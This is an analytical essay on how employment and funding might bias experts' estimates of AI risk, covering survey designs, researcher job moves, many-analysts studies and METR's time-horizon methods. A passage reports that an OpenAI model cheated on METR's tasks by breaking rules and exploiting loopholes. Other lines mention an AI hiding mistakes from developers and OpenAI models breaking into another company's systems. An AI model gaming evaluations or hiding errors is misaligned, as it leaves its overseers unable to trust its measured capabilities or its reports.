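The main objection is that people can reasonably react unevenly if they trust sources differently. Suppose an AI company publishes a safety evaluation of its own model. A distrustful reader thinks the company would report "safe" 90% of the time if the model were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. A report of safety then multiplies his odds of danger by 8/9, which lowers his estimate of danger from 10% to only 9%. He expects a report of danger 20% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe, so such a report doubles the odds and raises his estimate from 10% to 18%. His response is uneven even in log-odds, but it follows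 correctly from his view of the company, and he would be biased only if that view were unreasonable.

Surprising results can also make a reader doubt a study's methods without any distrust of the source. Suppose half of all studies are always right and the other half are no better than a coin toss, and the reader can't tell which kind he has in front of him. If he thinks a model is 10% likely to be dangerous and the study finds danger, the chance that the study is a good one is:

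(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 17%

If the study finds the model safe, the same calculation with 0.9 in place of 0.1 gives 64%. The participants in the death penalty experiment may have reasoned partly in this way.

### Reports with identical methods and opposite results

The best design has researchers rate the methods of reports that differ only in their results. For example, an investigator could write two versions of a report on whether an AI system hides its mistakes from its developers, keeping the methods, sample size and writing style the same. In one version the system often hides its mistakes, and in the other it almost never does. She would then randomly assign each researcher one version to rate. Michael Mahoney did something similar in 1977, when he sent journal reviewers manuscripts with identical methods and different results. They rated the methods more highly when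 the results supported their own theoretical outlook.

For funding bias, the investigator would compare the ratings by employer and funder. She should also have some researchers in each group rate the methods before they see any result. Here are invented average ratings out of ten:

| Group | No result shown | Alarming result | Reassuring result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company staff | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
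| Nonprofit staff | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

Company staff mark down the alarming report by one point, and nonprofit staff mark down the reassuring one by 1.5 points. Without the ratings from people who saw no result, the investigator would know that the groups reacted differently but not which reports each group had marked up or down. She can compare these ratings without knowing how dangerous AI is.

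The experimenter must still allow for reasonable doubt about surprising results. Nonprofit staff expect more deception, so they have more reason to doubt a study that finds none. Before handing out the reports, she should ask each person what result they expect, then compare company and nonprofit staff who have the same expectations. If they still react differently, their expectations can't explain the difference, though other differences between the groups could. She can also include a technical question in which neither employer has a stake. If company staff are equally harsh on unwelcome results there, the cause is probably a general habit of mind.

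The investigator also needs to randomize the sponsor named on the report, separately from the result. Half of each group could see a company as the sponsor and half a nonprofit, which would separate reactions to the source from reactions to the result. The source doesn't always matter. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether AI chatbots persuade people partly because they seem to have no political allegiance, and found that the conversations persuaded participants even when they thought they were talking to a human.

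The experiment would need a few hundred people. Suppose 200 company and 200 nonprofit researchers take part, half of each group reads each version, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' reactions is then 2 × √(4/100), or 0.4 points. The 2.5-point difference in the invented table would be easy to detect, but a half-point difference would not. Including researchers who are given no result, or splitting the sample by sponsor, would require more people.

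Specialists might also recognise a fictitious report or guess the purpose of the experiment. The investigator could instead use a real study whose results are not yet public, ask everyone to rate its methods under each possible outcome, and tell them the true result afterwards. She could also invite people who expect different answers to design the experiment with her. Bowes and colleagues (2025) did this in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, where researchers with competing hypotheses about whether conservatives or liberals respond less to evidence ran two studies with 6,181 Americans. They registered their plans in advance so that neither side could later choose an analysis that favoured its hypothesis.

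## Following researchers' views when their job or funding changes

Company staff and nonprofit staff may differ in temperament and training as well as in who pays them. An investigator can control for temperament and training by comparing one researcher's views before and after she changes employers. A pessimist with a philosophy degree will still be one after changing jobs, so neither trait can explain a change in her estimate of AI risk.

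### Comparing people who move with people who stay

The model from the first section needs two more terms, one for each person's fixed outlook and one for recent news:

estimate = true risk + fixed outlook + employer's influence + effect of news + individual error

Subtracting a person's earlier estimate from her later one removes the true risk and her fixed outlook. It doesn't remove the news, since a striking new AI model might change everybody's estimate in the same year. The investigator therefore also follows comparable people who kept their jobs, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example:

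| Group | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved from a nonprofit to a company | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| Stayed at a nonprofit | 18% | 16% | −2 points |
| Estimated effect of the move | | | −6 points |

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the movers' average would also have fallen by 2 points, to 18%, if they had stayed. Converted to odds, the movers' average fell to 0.55 times its earlier value and the stayers' average fell to 0.87 times its earlier value, so the move multiplied the odds by about 0.63. Odds are the safer scale when the two groups start far apart.

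Nobody can observe what the movers would have thought in their old jobs, but estimates from before the move provide some evidence. Suppose that in the two years before the move, the future movers' estimates had already fallen from 28% to 20%, while the stayers' had fallen from 20% to 18%. The movers' estimates then fell 6 points more than the stayers' both before and after the move, so the move had no additional effect.

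A temporary spike in a researcher's worry about AI risk can also make a job change seem to have altered her views. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter showed that people who entered job-training programmes had earned unusually little just beforehand, so part of their later recovery would have happened without the training. Similarly, a researcher may resign when she is most worried and become less worried afterwards wherever she works. A single estimate from before the move cannot rule this out.

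Even a sound estimate of −6 points would not show whether the company or the nonprofit distorts her judgment.

### Three explanations for a new estimate

When someone's public estimate changes around the time of a move, the money may have changed her belief, a changed belief may have caused the move, or the move may have changed only what she could say aloud. The explanations differ in timing:

| Explanation | Private estimate | Public estimate |
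| --- | --- | --- |
| Money changed the belief | Changes after the move | Changes after the move |
| A changed belief caused the move | Changes before the move | Changes before or after the move |
| The move changed what she could say | Stays the same | Changes after the move |

When a researcher's public statements change after she takes a new job, an investigator who has only those statements may be unable to tell whether her private estimate of the risk has changed too. A new job also brings new information. Someone who joins an AI company and sees its unreleased models may have good reasons to change her private estimate, and that change would come at the same time as one caused by her salary.

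### Researchers who left AI companies

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 after ten years. That March, he had told CBS it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and declined to say more. After leaving, he put the chance at between 10% and 50%, according to *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026).

Hinton said when he left Google that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had acted responsibly. He also said he had recently stopped believing that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. By his account, his belief changed before he left, and leaving let him speak freely. We can't check this with numbers, because his phrase "not inconceivable" could mean a 1% or a 50% risk.

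Two of Hinton's peers provide a rough comparison. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, remained a university professor, yet Alexander notes that he too began campaigning about AI risk in 2023. The same news may have alarmed both men, in which case Hinton's belief need not have depended on his job. Yann LeCun, the third winner, dismissed the danger while he worked at Meta. He now runs his own AI company and still says he isn't worried, but both jobs gave him a reason to be reassuring. Three people are far too few to show a trend. Estimates also change without any new job, as Hinton's did in December 2024, when he put the risk at 10–20% over the next three decades.

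The departures from OpenAI in 2024 show how contracts can hide people's views. That May, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that spring, refused to sign, although by Alexander's account this could have cost him $2 million. Within days, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares. It also released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

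Before OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, a former employee's silence was little evidence that he was unworried about AI risk. The release is useful to an investigator because it changed what people were free to say without giving them a new employer. She could compare public statements from before and after the release, both for former staff who had signed and for those who had refused. If only the signers expressed more alarm afterward, self-censorship would be the most likely explanation. But many former employees still owned OpenAI shares, and some may have spoken up because the contracts themselves had angered them.

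Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, but he then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, so he now has an interest in people being alarmed. He put the chance of disaster at 70% in June 2024, and Alexander now reports that his estimate is about 80%. Money could explain the rise, but so could two years of rapid AI progress. He has also moved the other way, becoming more optimistic in July 2026 that people would handle AI wisely, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

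Jacob Coxon helped train models at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter in which AI company employees asked the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development. He switched to safety research in early September and resigned a week later, on September 8, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives".

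Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He told her he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. However, he kept his OpenAI shares. When a Stanford professor later asked him why, he said he liked money and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. His warnings could lower the value of those shares by making investors nervous, or raise it by making AI look powerful.

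He said he made the move because his belief had changed. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety and that he was worried about what competition would lead it to do. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he also said many executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press but express fear in private.

Some researchers who stayed in their jobs also sounded alarmed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. The Free Press Journal reports both figures as the risk without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown.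 Hubinger's post, as Stanciuc quotes it, includes no such condition, so an investigator should record the exact words.

None of these reports gives a numerical estimate from Coxon himself, either before or after he left, so a difference-in-differences analysis can't include his resignation. At Stanford he said he was unsure that leaving had been right and might return to an AI company, but he didn't say that he had become less worried.

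### Researchers who joined AI companies

Joseph Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy when he wrote the six-step argument for catastrophe described earlier. In 2021 he put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022, still at Open Philanthropy, he raised it to more than 10%. When he announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, he still described the risk as in the double digits. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* as an Anthropic employee.

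These statements show no sudden change of view, but a moderate change could easily go unnoticed. The invented movers in the table above went from 20% to 12%, and both figures are in the double digits. Hubinger's "above 10%" would also fit both figures. To test whether joining Anthropic changed his view, an investigator would need an estimate from before he joined, for the same outcome and over the same length of time.

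Dario Amodei's public record goes back further, to a 62-page debate from October 2013 that Alexander cites. In it, Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence before he worked in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried that an arms race would lead companies to neglect safety. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he later left because he wanted to build a more trusted model.

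Owning part of Anthropic therefore can't have created his concern, but it could have strengthened or weakened it. In 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and in 2025, after Anthropic had become many times more valuable, he gave a 25% chance that things would go really badly. If the rising value of his stake had made him more reassuring, we would have expected the later estimate to be lower, unless worrying news offset the effect.

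Investigators also have to decide when the financial interest began. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. They married before Anthropic existed, so his household had a stake in the company long before he took a job there. An estimate he gave the week before he started would therefore not show his views before he had a financial interest.

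The hope of a job can have the same effect. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated became more generous to those companies before they moved, relative to other agencies' ratings. Anthropic gives all candidates a culture interview that includes a question about putting the company's mission ahead of its future share price, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A researcher who hopes to work there has a reason to sound committed to safety, so investigators should record researchers' risk estimates before they apply.

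### Changes that researchers did not choose

Researchers usually choose their jobs, so a change of belief may have caused a move rather than resulted from it. A job or funding change forced by outside events avoids this problem if those events are unrelated to the researcher's views on AI.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund comes close to a random change in funding, because its grantees lost money for reasons unrelated to their opinions of AI. The fund spent money from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, on projects that included AI safety. Its staff resigned on November 10, 2022, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. AI Impacts was among the grantees.

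Suppose that 40% of the researchers who lost a grant took jobs at AI companies, compared with 10% of similar researchers whose funders survived. Suppose also that average estimates fell by 1.8 points more in the first group. The collapse pushed an extra 30% of people into companies, so the estimated effect on each of them is:

−1.8 / 0.30 = −6 points

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that losing the grant affected estimates only by sending people to companies. Those who stayed in the field had to compete for money from the remaining funders, such as Open Philanthropy, which also cared about AI catastrophe, so their incentive to sound alarmed could have grown even though they had lost a funder. Recipients also had to worry that the bankruptcy lawyers would demand past grants back, which could have made them more cautious in public.

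OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, only 19 days after the bankruptcy filing, and many people reconsidered their views of AI that winter. A before-and-after comparison of FTX grantees alone would mix the effects of the two events. Grantees of other funders saw ChatGPT as well, so comparing how the two groups' views changed removes its effect if both reacted to it in the same way.

Acquisitions are another source of shocks. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders chose to sell, but most of the staff had no say. An investigator would have to follow everyone who worked there the day before the announcement, including those who later quit, because the people most worried about Google might have left first. Old estimates may again be too vague to help. In 2011 Shane Legg, one of the founders, said the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5% or 50%.

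Share vesting schedules create smaller changes in incentives. An Anthropic employee's first shares vest six months after she starts, regardless of how worried she is at the time. If employees' public statements became more alarming in the seventh month while their anonymous risk estimates stayed the same, fear of losing the shares had probably kept them quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Surveying employees before and after they can sell their shares could show whether their estimates depend on holding the stock.

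A funding cut is poor evidence if the funder made it because of the researchers' opinions. For example, a foundation that drops a group for being too alarmist has chosen which group to cut based on the opinions the investigator wants to measure.

### Data for a proper study

The cases above are individual histories, mostly without a comparison group or an exact earlier estimate. A study would have to survey each person at least twice before a move and twice after it, using the same question, definition and deadline. It would need confidential answers as well as public statements, to distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in freedom to speak. It would also need the dates of job applications, offers, grants and share vesting, and would have to keep following people who leave the field.

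Following the same people over time requires a smaller sample. If changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 50 movers and 50 stayers the standard error of the estimated effect is 10 × √(2/50), or 2 points, so an effect of 6 points would be clear. Detecting an effect of 3 points equally clearly would take 200 movers and 200 stayers. Comparing different people at a single date would take about 265 people in each group to reach a standard error of 2 points, assuming the standard deviation of 23 points from the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

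Finding enough researchers who move is the harder part. If 5% of a panel of 300 moved between nonprofits and companies each year, finding 50 would take more than three years. LEAP already surveys many of the same experts repeatedly, so it could start by recording every change of employer and funder. AI Impacts could do something similar by inviting past survey respondents to answer again.

### Statements against financial interest

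Without such data, people often judge sincerity by whether a statement could cost the speaker money. *Pacing the Frontier* looks like a strong example, because in it more than 1,100 employees of AI companies warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on July 28 has 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. In total, 267 signed anonymously, perhaps because they expected signing to hurt them.

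Most signers probably risked little by signing. In the letter, they didn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Amodei signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Sam Altman had also said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace AI development (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

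Signing a letter can be stronger evidence of worry when it puts the signer's job at risk. Suppose 10% of worried employees and 5% of unworried ones would sign a letter their boss supports. The likelihood ratio is then 2, meaning a worried employee is twice as likely to sign as an unworried one. If signing put their jobs at risk, perhaps only 2% of the worried and 0.1% of the unworried would sign. There would be far fewer signatures, but the likelihood ratio would rise to 20.

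A count that thezvi reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's staff may be more worried, partly because the company selects for commitment to its mission, or they may have felt safer signing after their chief executive had. The letter gives no probability of catastrophe, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it was "softpedaling" a disagreement between experts who put the risk at 2–20% and others who put it above 90%.

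Critics reply that slowing AI development could serve the companies' interests. When Amodei published an essay in September calling for a slower pace, David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, told him and Altman to slow down without waiting for the government. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him as writing that otherwise their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. Sacks and Karpf were criticising the companies' leaders rather than the employees' letter, but the same incentive could explain why the companies endorsed it.

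Coxon suggested a different interest at Stanford, where he said that the companies pay "lip service" to slowing down so that worried employees don't leave in large numbers. If he is right, the employees could be entirely sincere while their employer endorses a slowdown in order to keep them.

In answer to Sacks, the companies can point to experts who told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals, and that outsiders need a way to verify that everyone has slowed. Alexander adds that the leaders' warnings are older than their companies, and he calls the corporate-plot theory "clearly false". This history is strong evidence that the leaders did not invent the worry to sell shares, but weaker evidence that self-interest doesn't affect which remedies they now favour, since a sincere person can still prefer rules that suit his company.

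In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that no supporter of Amodei's proposal had named a model it would delay, although Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. A pause costs a company money, so it is better evidence of concern than endorsing the proposal. It could still be good business if customers want more reliable models, as Sacks argued.

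Employees have had chances to sign statements that could hurt them more professionally. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety reports more than 50,000 signatories, but SiliconANGLE (2025) mentions only two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* had 863 signatories from those two companies on July 28. Fear of their employers could explain the difference, but many employees may oppose a ban. OpenAI's models had also broken into another company's systems shortly before the second letter, which could have led more employees to sign it.

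Staff sometimes oppose their employers openly. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them earlier in 2026 to resist military demands for looser limits on AI, while both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon. The letter concerned surveillance and weapons, so it is little evidence of how likely the employees think extinction is. A letter asking their own company to delay a particular model it is about to sell would be a closer test.

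## Giving the same evidence to many analysts

A researcher who joins an AI company gains access to new evidence along with her new salary, so it is hard to tell which of them changed her mind. An investigator can remove differences in evidence by giving many teams the same data and the same question. If their answers still differ, the differences must come from choices the teams made during the analysis, such as which cases to leave out, which outcome to measure and which statistical model to fit:

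estimate = correct answer for these data + effect of the team's choices

As in a survey, the investigator can measure the gap between company and nonprofit teams without knowing the correct answer, but the gap doesn't show which group was closer to it. To count the gap as funding bias, she has to assume that the two groups would have made similar choices without their employers' influence. That assumption holds only if the groups have similar training and understand the question the same way.

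The method became widely known in 2018, when Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues had 29 teams test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams fitted 29 different models to the same data, and their results ranged from modestly negative to strongly positive. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed*, argue that the results varied mainly because the teams interpreted an unclear question differently. When Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the data with a precise question, the results varied only within a narrow range. If company and nonprofit teams tended to interpret a vague question differently, the difference in their results could look like funding bias.

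### The immigration experiment

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test the politically charged hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every team received the same survey data, covering 31 countries and up to five years between 1985 and 2016. The teams first reproduced a published study, then designed their own analysis and submitted a plan before running it. The organisers promised everyone co-authorship whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result to get credit.

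The 71 teams reported estimates from 1,253 statistical models, no two identical. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, meaning that immigration lowers support, and 16.9% were significantly positive. The rest were not clearly different from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions, of which 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 called it untestable with these data. The organisers catalogued 107 features of the analyses and teams, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. They found no significant link between a team's results and its members' earlier views on immigration.

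In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell thinks the spread is less worrying than it looks. The teams could choose between two measures of immigration and six of policy support, so they were testing several hypotheses. Much of the variation was between different models from the same team, and most results lay close to zero, as in the study the teams had reproduced. In *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke say they wanted to imitate a situation social scientists often face, in which they have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

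An investigator looking for funding bias must decide how many choices to leave to the teams. If she lets them choose which outcome to measure, honest differences in interpretation will add to the spread of their results. But if she fixes the outcome, the data cleaning and the model, they will agree only because she has removed every choice that could have revealed a bias.

### A link between views and results

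Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reported the link that the original analysis had not found. Before seeing the data, the researchers had rated on a scale from 0 to 6 whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau called a team anti-immigration if at least one member answered 1 or 2 (nobody chose 0), and pro-immigration if more than half its members answered 5 or 6.

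| Teams | Number | Average estimate | Average peer rating of methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Pro-immigration | 31 | +0.014 | −0.33 |

The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by only 0.033. After Borjas and Breznau controlled for team size, experience and academic discipline, the gap grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031 and a p-value of 0.008. A shift of that size would move an estimate from the 16th percentile of all the results to the 63rd.

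They say the original analysis missed the link between the teams' views and their results because it held the teams' modelling choices constant. If views affect results through those choices, holding the choices constant hides the effect. Suppose company researchers get low estimates of AI risk by counting only disasters with more than a million deaths. An investigator who compared only analyses that used this threshold would find no difference between company and nonprofit researchers, and so miss the bias.

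Borjas and Breznau traced 68% of the gap to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey's questions into a single outcome
- whether to measure immigration as the share of foreign-born residents or as yearly net migration
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

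Part of that 68% is circular, because each combination's score is the average estimate of the models that used it. Only anti-immigration teams used the lowest-scoring combinations, so those scores are just averages of those teams' own estimates.

The peer ratings are more useful for detecting bias because the researchers rated each other's methods from written descriptions, without seeing the results. Moderate teams received the highest ratings. But the raters may have preferred conventional methods, and Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional method may be closer to the truth.

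### The dispute over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but think the link is an artefact. They object mainly to the controls for academic discipline. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that some teams were alone in their category in Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines. A control for a one-team category absorbs everything distinctive about that team, so its results no longer affect the estimated link. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the claimed pattern. When they included those teams, the link was no longer statistically significant.

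In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau reply that there was no coding error and that their conclusions need no correction. Another version of the reply adds that the two critics have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which suggests that the critics may be biased too. But they could also have this record because they choose studies that already look doubtful.

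Both sides ran a multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible version of an analysis on the same data and reporting all the results. They got opposite answers. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions and found a significant link in 88.2% of them, using a lenient threshold of p < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant positive link in only three, according to the blog post. Those three were the original model and two close variants. The answers differ because the two pairs of researchers disagree about which versions are defensible. In a separate dispute, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) also argue in *Reply to Auspurg* that what counts as a justified model is heavily contested.

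Whether or not "error" is the right word, the link is weak evidence of ideological bias, because it rests on nine anti-immigration teams and disappears when four other teams are fully counted. The experiment is still a good template for AI research because the organisers recorded participants' views in advance and published enough detail for others to challenge every step.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

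Analysts of AI data have just as much freedom. The time horizons that METR publishes, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated, are a good example because METR has documented how its own choices affect them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the calculation. METR has about 230 tasks and assigns each a length, which is the time a skilled person needs for it. Some lengths come from timing people and others are estimates. An AI system attempts each task about eight times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results:

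chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which the system succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For example, a system with an *h* of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6 should complete one-hour tasks about 82% of the time, and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. With the same *h* and a *β* of 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

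Until March 3, 2026, METR's program also penalised steep curves, which was a mistake. The penalty made every curve too flat. It tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak systems and raise those of strong ones, so it exaggerated the progress between them. Removing it cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. Any single mistake has to go in one direction or the other, so this one is weak evidence for a critic who suspects safety nonprofits of leaning toward alarm. METR also found the mistake and published the correction itself.

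Correcting the mistake still left many defensible ways to analyse the same attempts. These are some of the 50% horizons that METR's data give for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model:

| Method | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| The same slope *β* for every AI system | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
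| Only private tasks, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The method that uses one slope for all systems predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method did. The adjustment for task lengths matters because a single person's time can easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the longest times in noisy data are usually exaggerated. Dropping the public tasks guards against counting successes by systems that saw the answers in training. But Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the ones it did unusually well on, so dropping them may discard real successes.

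Nearly all these alternatives lower the 50% horizon, but many of them also raise the 80% horizon, in some cases to double its standard value. METR's method therefore makes AI look more capable on the 50% measure and less capable on the 80% measure. A critic who saw only the 50% results might suspect METR of choosing the most alarming method, but a consistent bias is hard to square with both sets of results. The alternative estimates also mostly fall within METR's published margins of error, which often span a factor of two in each direction. One of the metric's main authors had already warned in January that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026).

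### A model that cheats on the test

The way METR scores cheating can matter far more than the shape of the curve. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. By that rule, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting those attempts as successes raised the horizon to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). That is about 24 times as long and beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. A third way of scoring those attempts gave 71 hours.

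People could choose among these figures to suit their employer. Someone at OpenAI who wanted to reassure regulators could cite 11.3 hours, since a model that has to cheat hasn't shown it can do the work. Someone at a safety nonprofit could cite 270 hours, since the nonprofit worries about AI systems that reach their goals by breaking rules. But a salesperson might also prefer 270 hours, and a worried researcher could accept 11.3 hours and find the rate of cheating more alarming than any time horizon. An investigator would therefore have to predict each group's choice in advance.

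METR had its own reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which gave it special access to the model, including a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. Because this access involved sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR still made clear in the post that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating, which is some evidence that the review did not force METR to report only the most convenient figure.

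### A trial with two headlines

Even a randomised experiment leaves analysts with choices. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology, a skill that could contribute to making a biological weapon. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without a language model. On the primary endpoint, the measure of success chosen in advance, 5.2% of those with a language model succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. But the team also fitted a statistical model afterwards, and estimated from it that people with a language model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

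A company could truthfully report that its technology gave novices no measurable advantage. The primary endpoint also deserves priority, because nobody could have chosen it to fit the results. But so few people succeeded that it provides little evidence about whether the models helped. With 153 participants, the percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, so two more successes would have put the group with language models ahead. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with a model to 6 points better.

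A biosecurity nonprofit could just as truthfully report the figure of 1.4. If that interval is a 95% interval and the uncertainty is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, there is about an 85% chance that language models helped. A sceptic would reply that the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and that designing the analysis after the trial gives researchers more freedom to find an effect.

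### A study for AI risk

Nobody seems to have given many teams the same data on AI risk and compared their results by funder. Informal reanalyses come closest. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, and outsiders have used them to build their own models of time horizons. In a comment on one such reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR says he had recently built a similar model and agrees with the outsider's approach to the 80% horizon. But volunteers who choose to reanalyse METR's data are unlikely to be typical of their employers.

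A proper study could use a new laboratory trial whose results are still secret. The organisers would record each analyst's employer, grants and shares, and ask in advance what effect they expect language models to have. They would then randomly assign what each team believes it is analysing, since they can't randomly assign analysts to funders. Half the teams in each group would learn that the trial tested language models, and the other half would receive the same numbers labelled as a trial of a training video.

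Merely hiding which participants had help would not be enough, because a team that wanted a reassuring result could still choose methods that rarely detect any difference. If the team thinks the data are about a training video, it has no such motive. The organisers would have to warn everyone beforehand that some descriptions might be false. Here are invented average estimates of how many times likelier people were to succeed with help:

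| Teams | Told it was a language model | Told it was a training video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Nonprofit | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The small gap in the right-hand column reflects differences in training and habit. Knowing the real subject lowers the company teams' estimate from 1.3 to 1.1 and raises the nonprofit teams' from 1.4 to 1.6. Both shifts suit the teams' employers, but prior beliefs could produce the same pattern, so the organisers would again need to compare company and nonprofit teams that had expected the same effect.

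Each team would also submit a plan before receiving the data. Borjas and Breznau could not see which models the teams in the immigration experiment had tried and abandoned, but the organisers of a new study could keep the data on a server that logs every analysis. They could then check whether company teams mostly departed from their plans in ways that lowered the risk estimate, and nonprofit teams in ways that raised it. Analysts from both groups would also rate the methods without seeing the results or who had produced them, which would extend the experiments on how readers judge studies. If teams abandoned highly rated methods for poorly rated ones that gave a more convenient answer, honest differences in method would be a less likely explanation for the gap between the groups' estimates.

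The study would need many teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of *d* standard deviations between two equally large groups at the usual 5% threshold, it needs about:

teams per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

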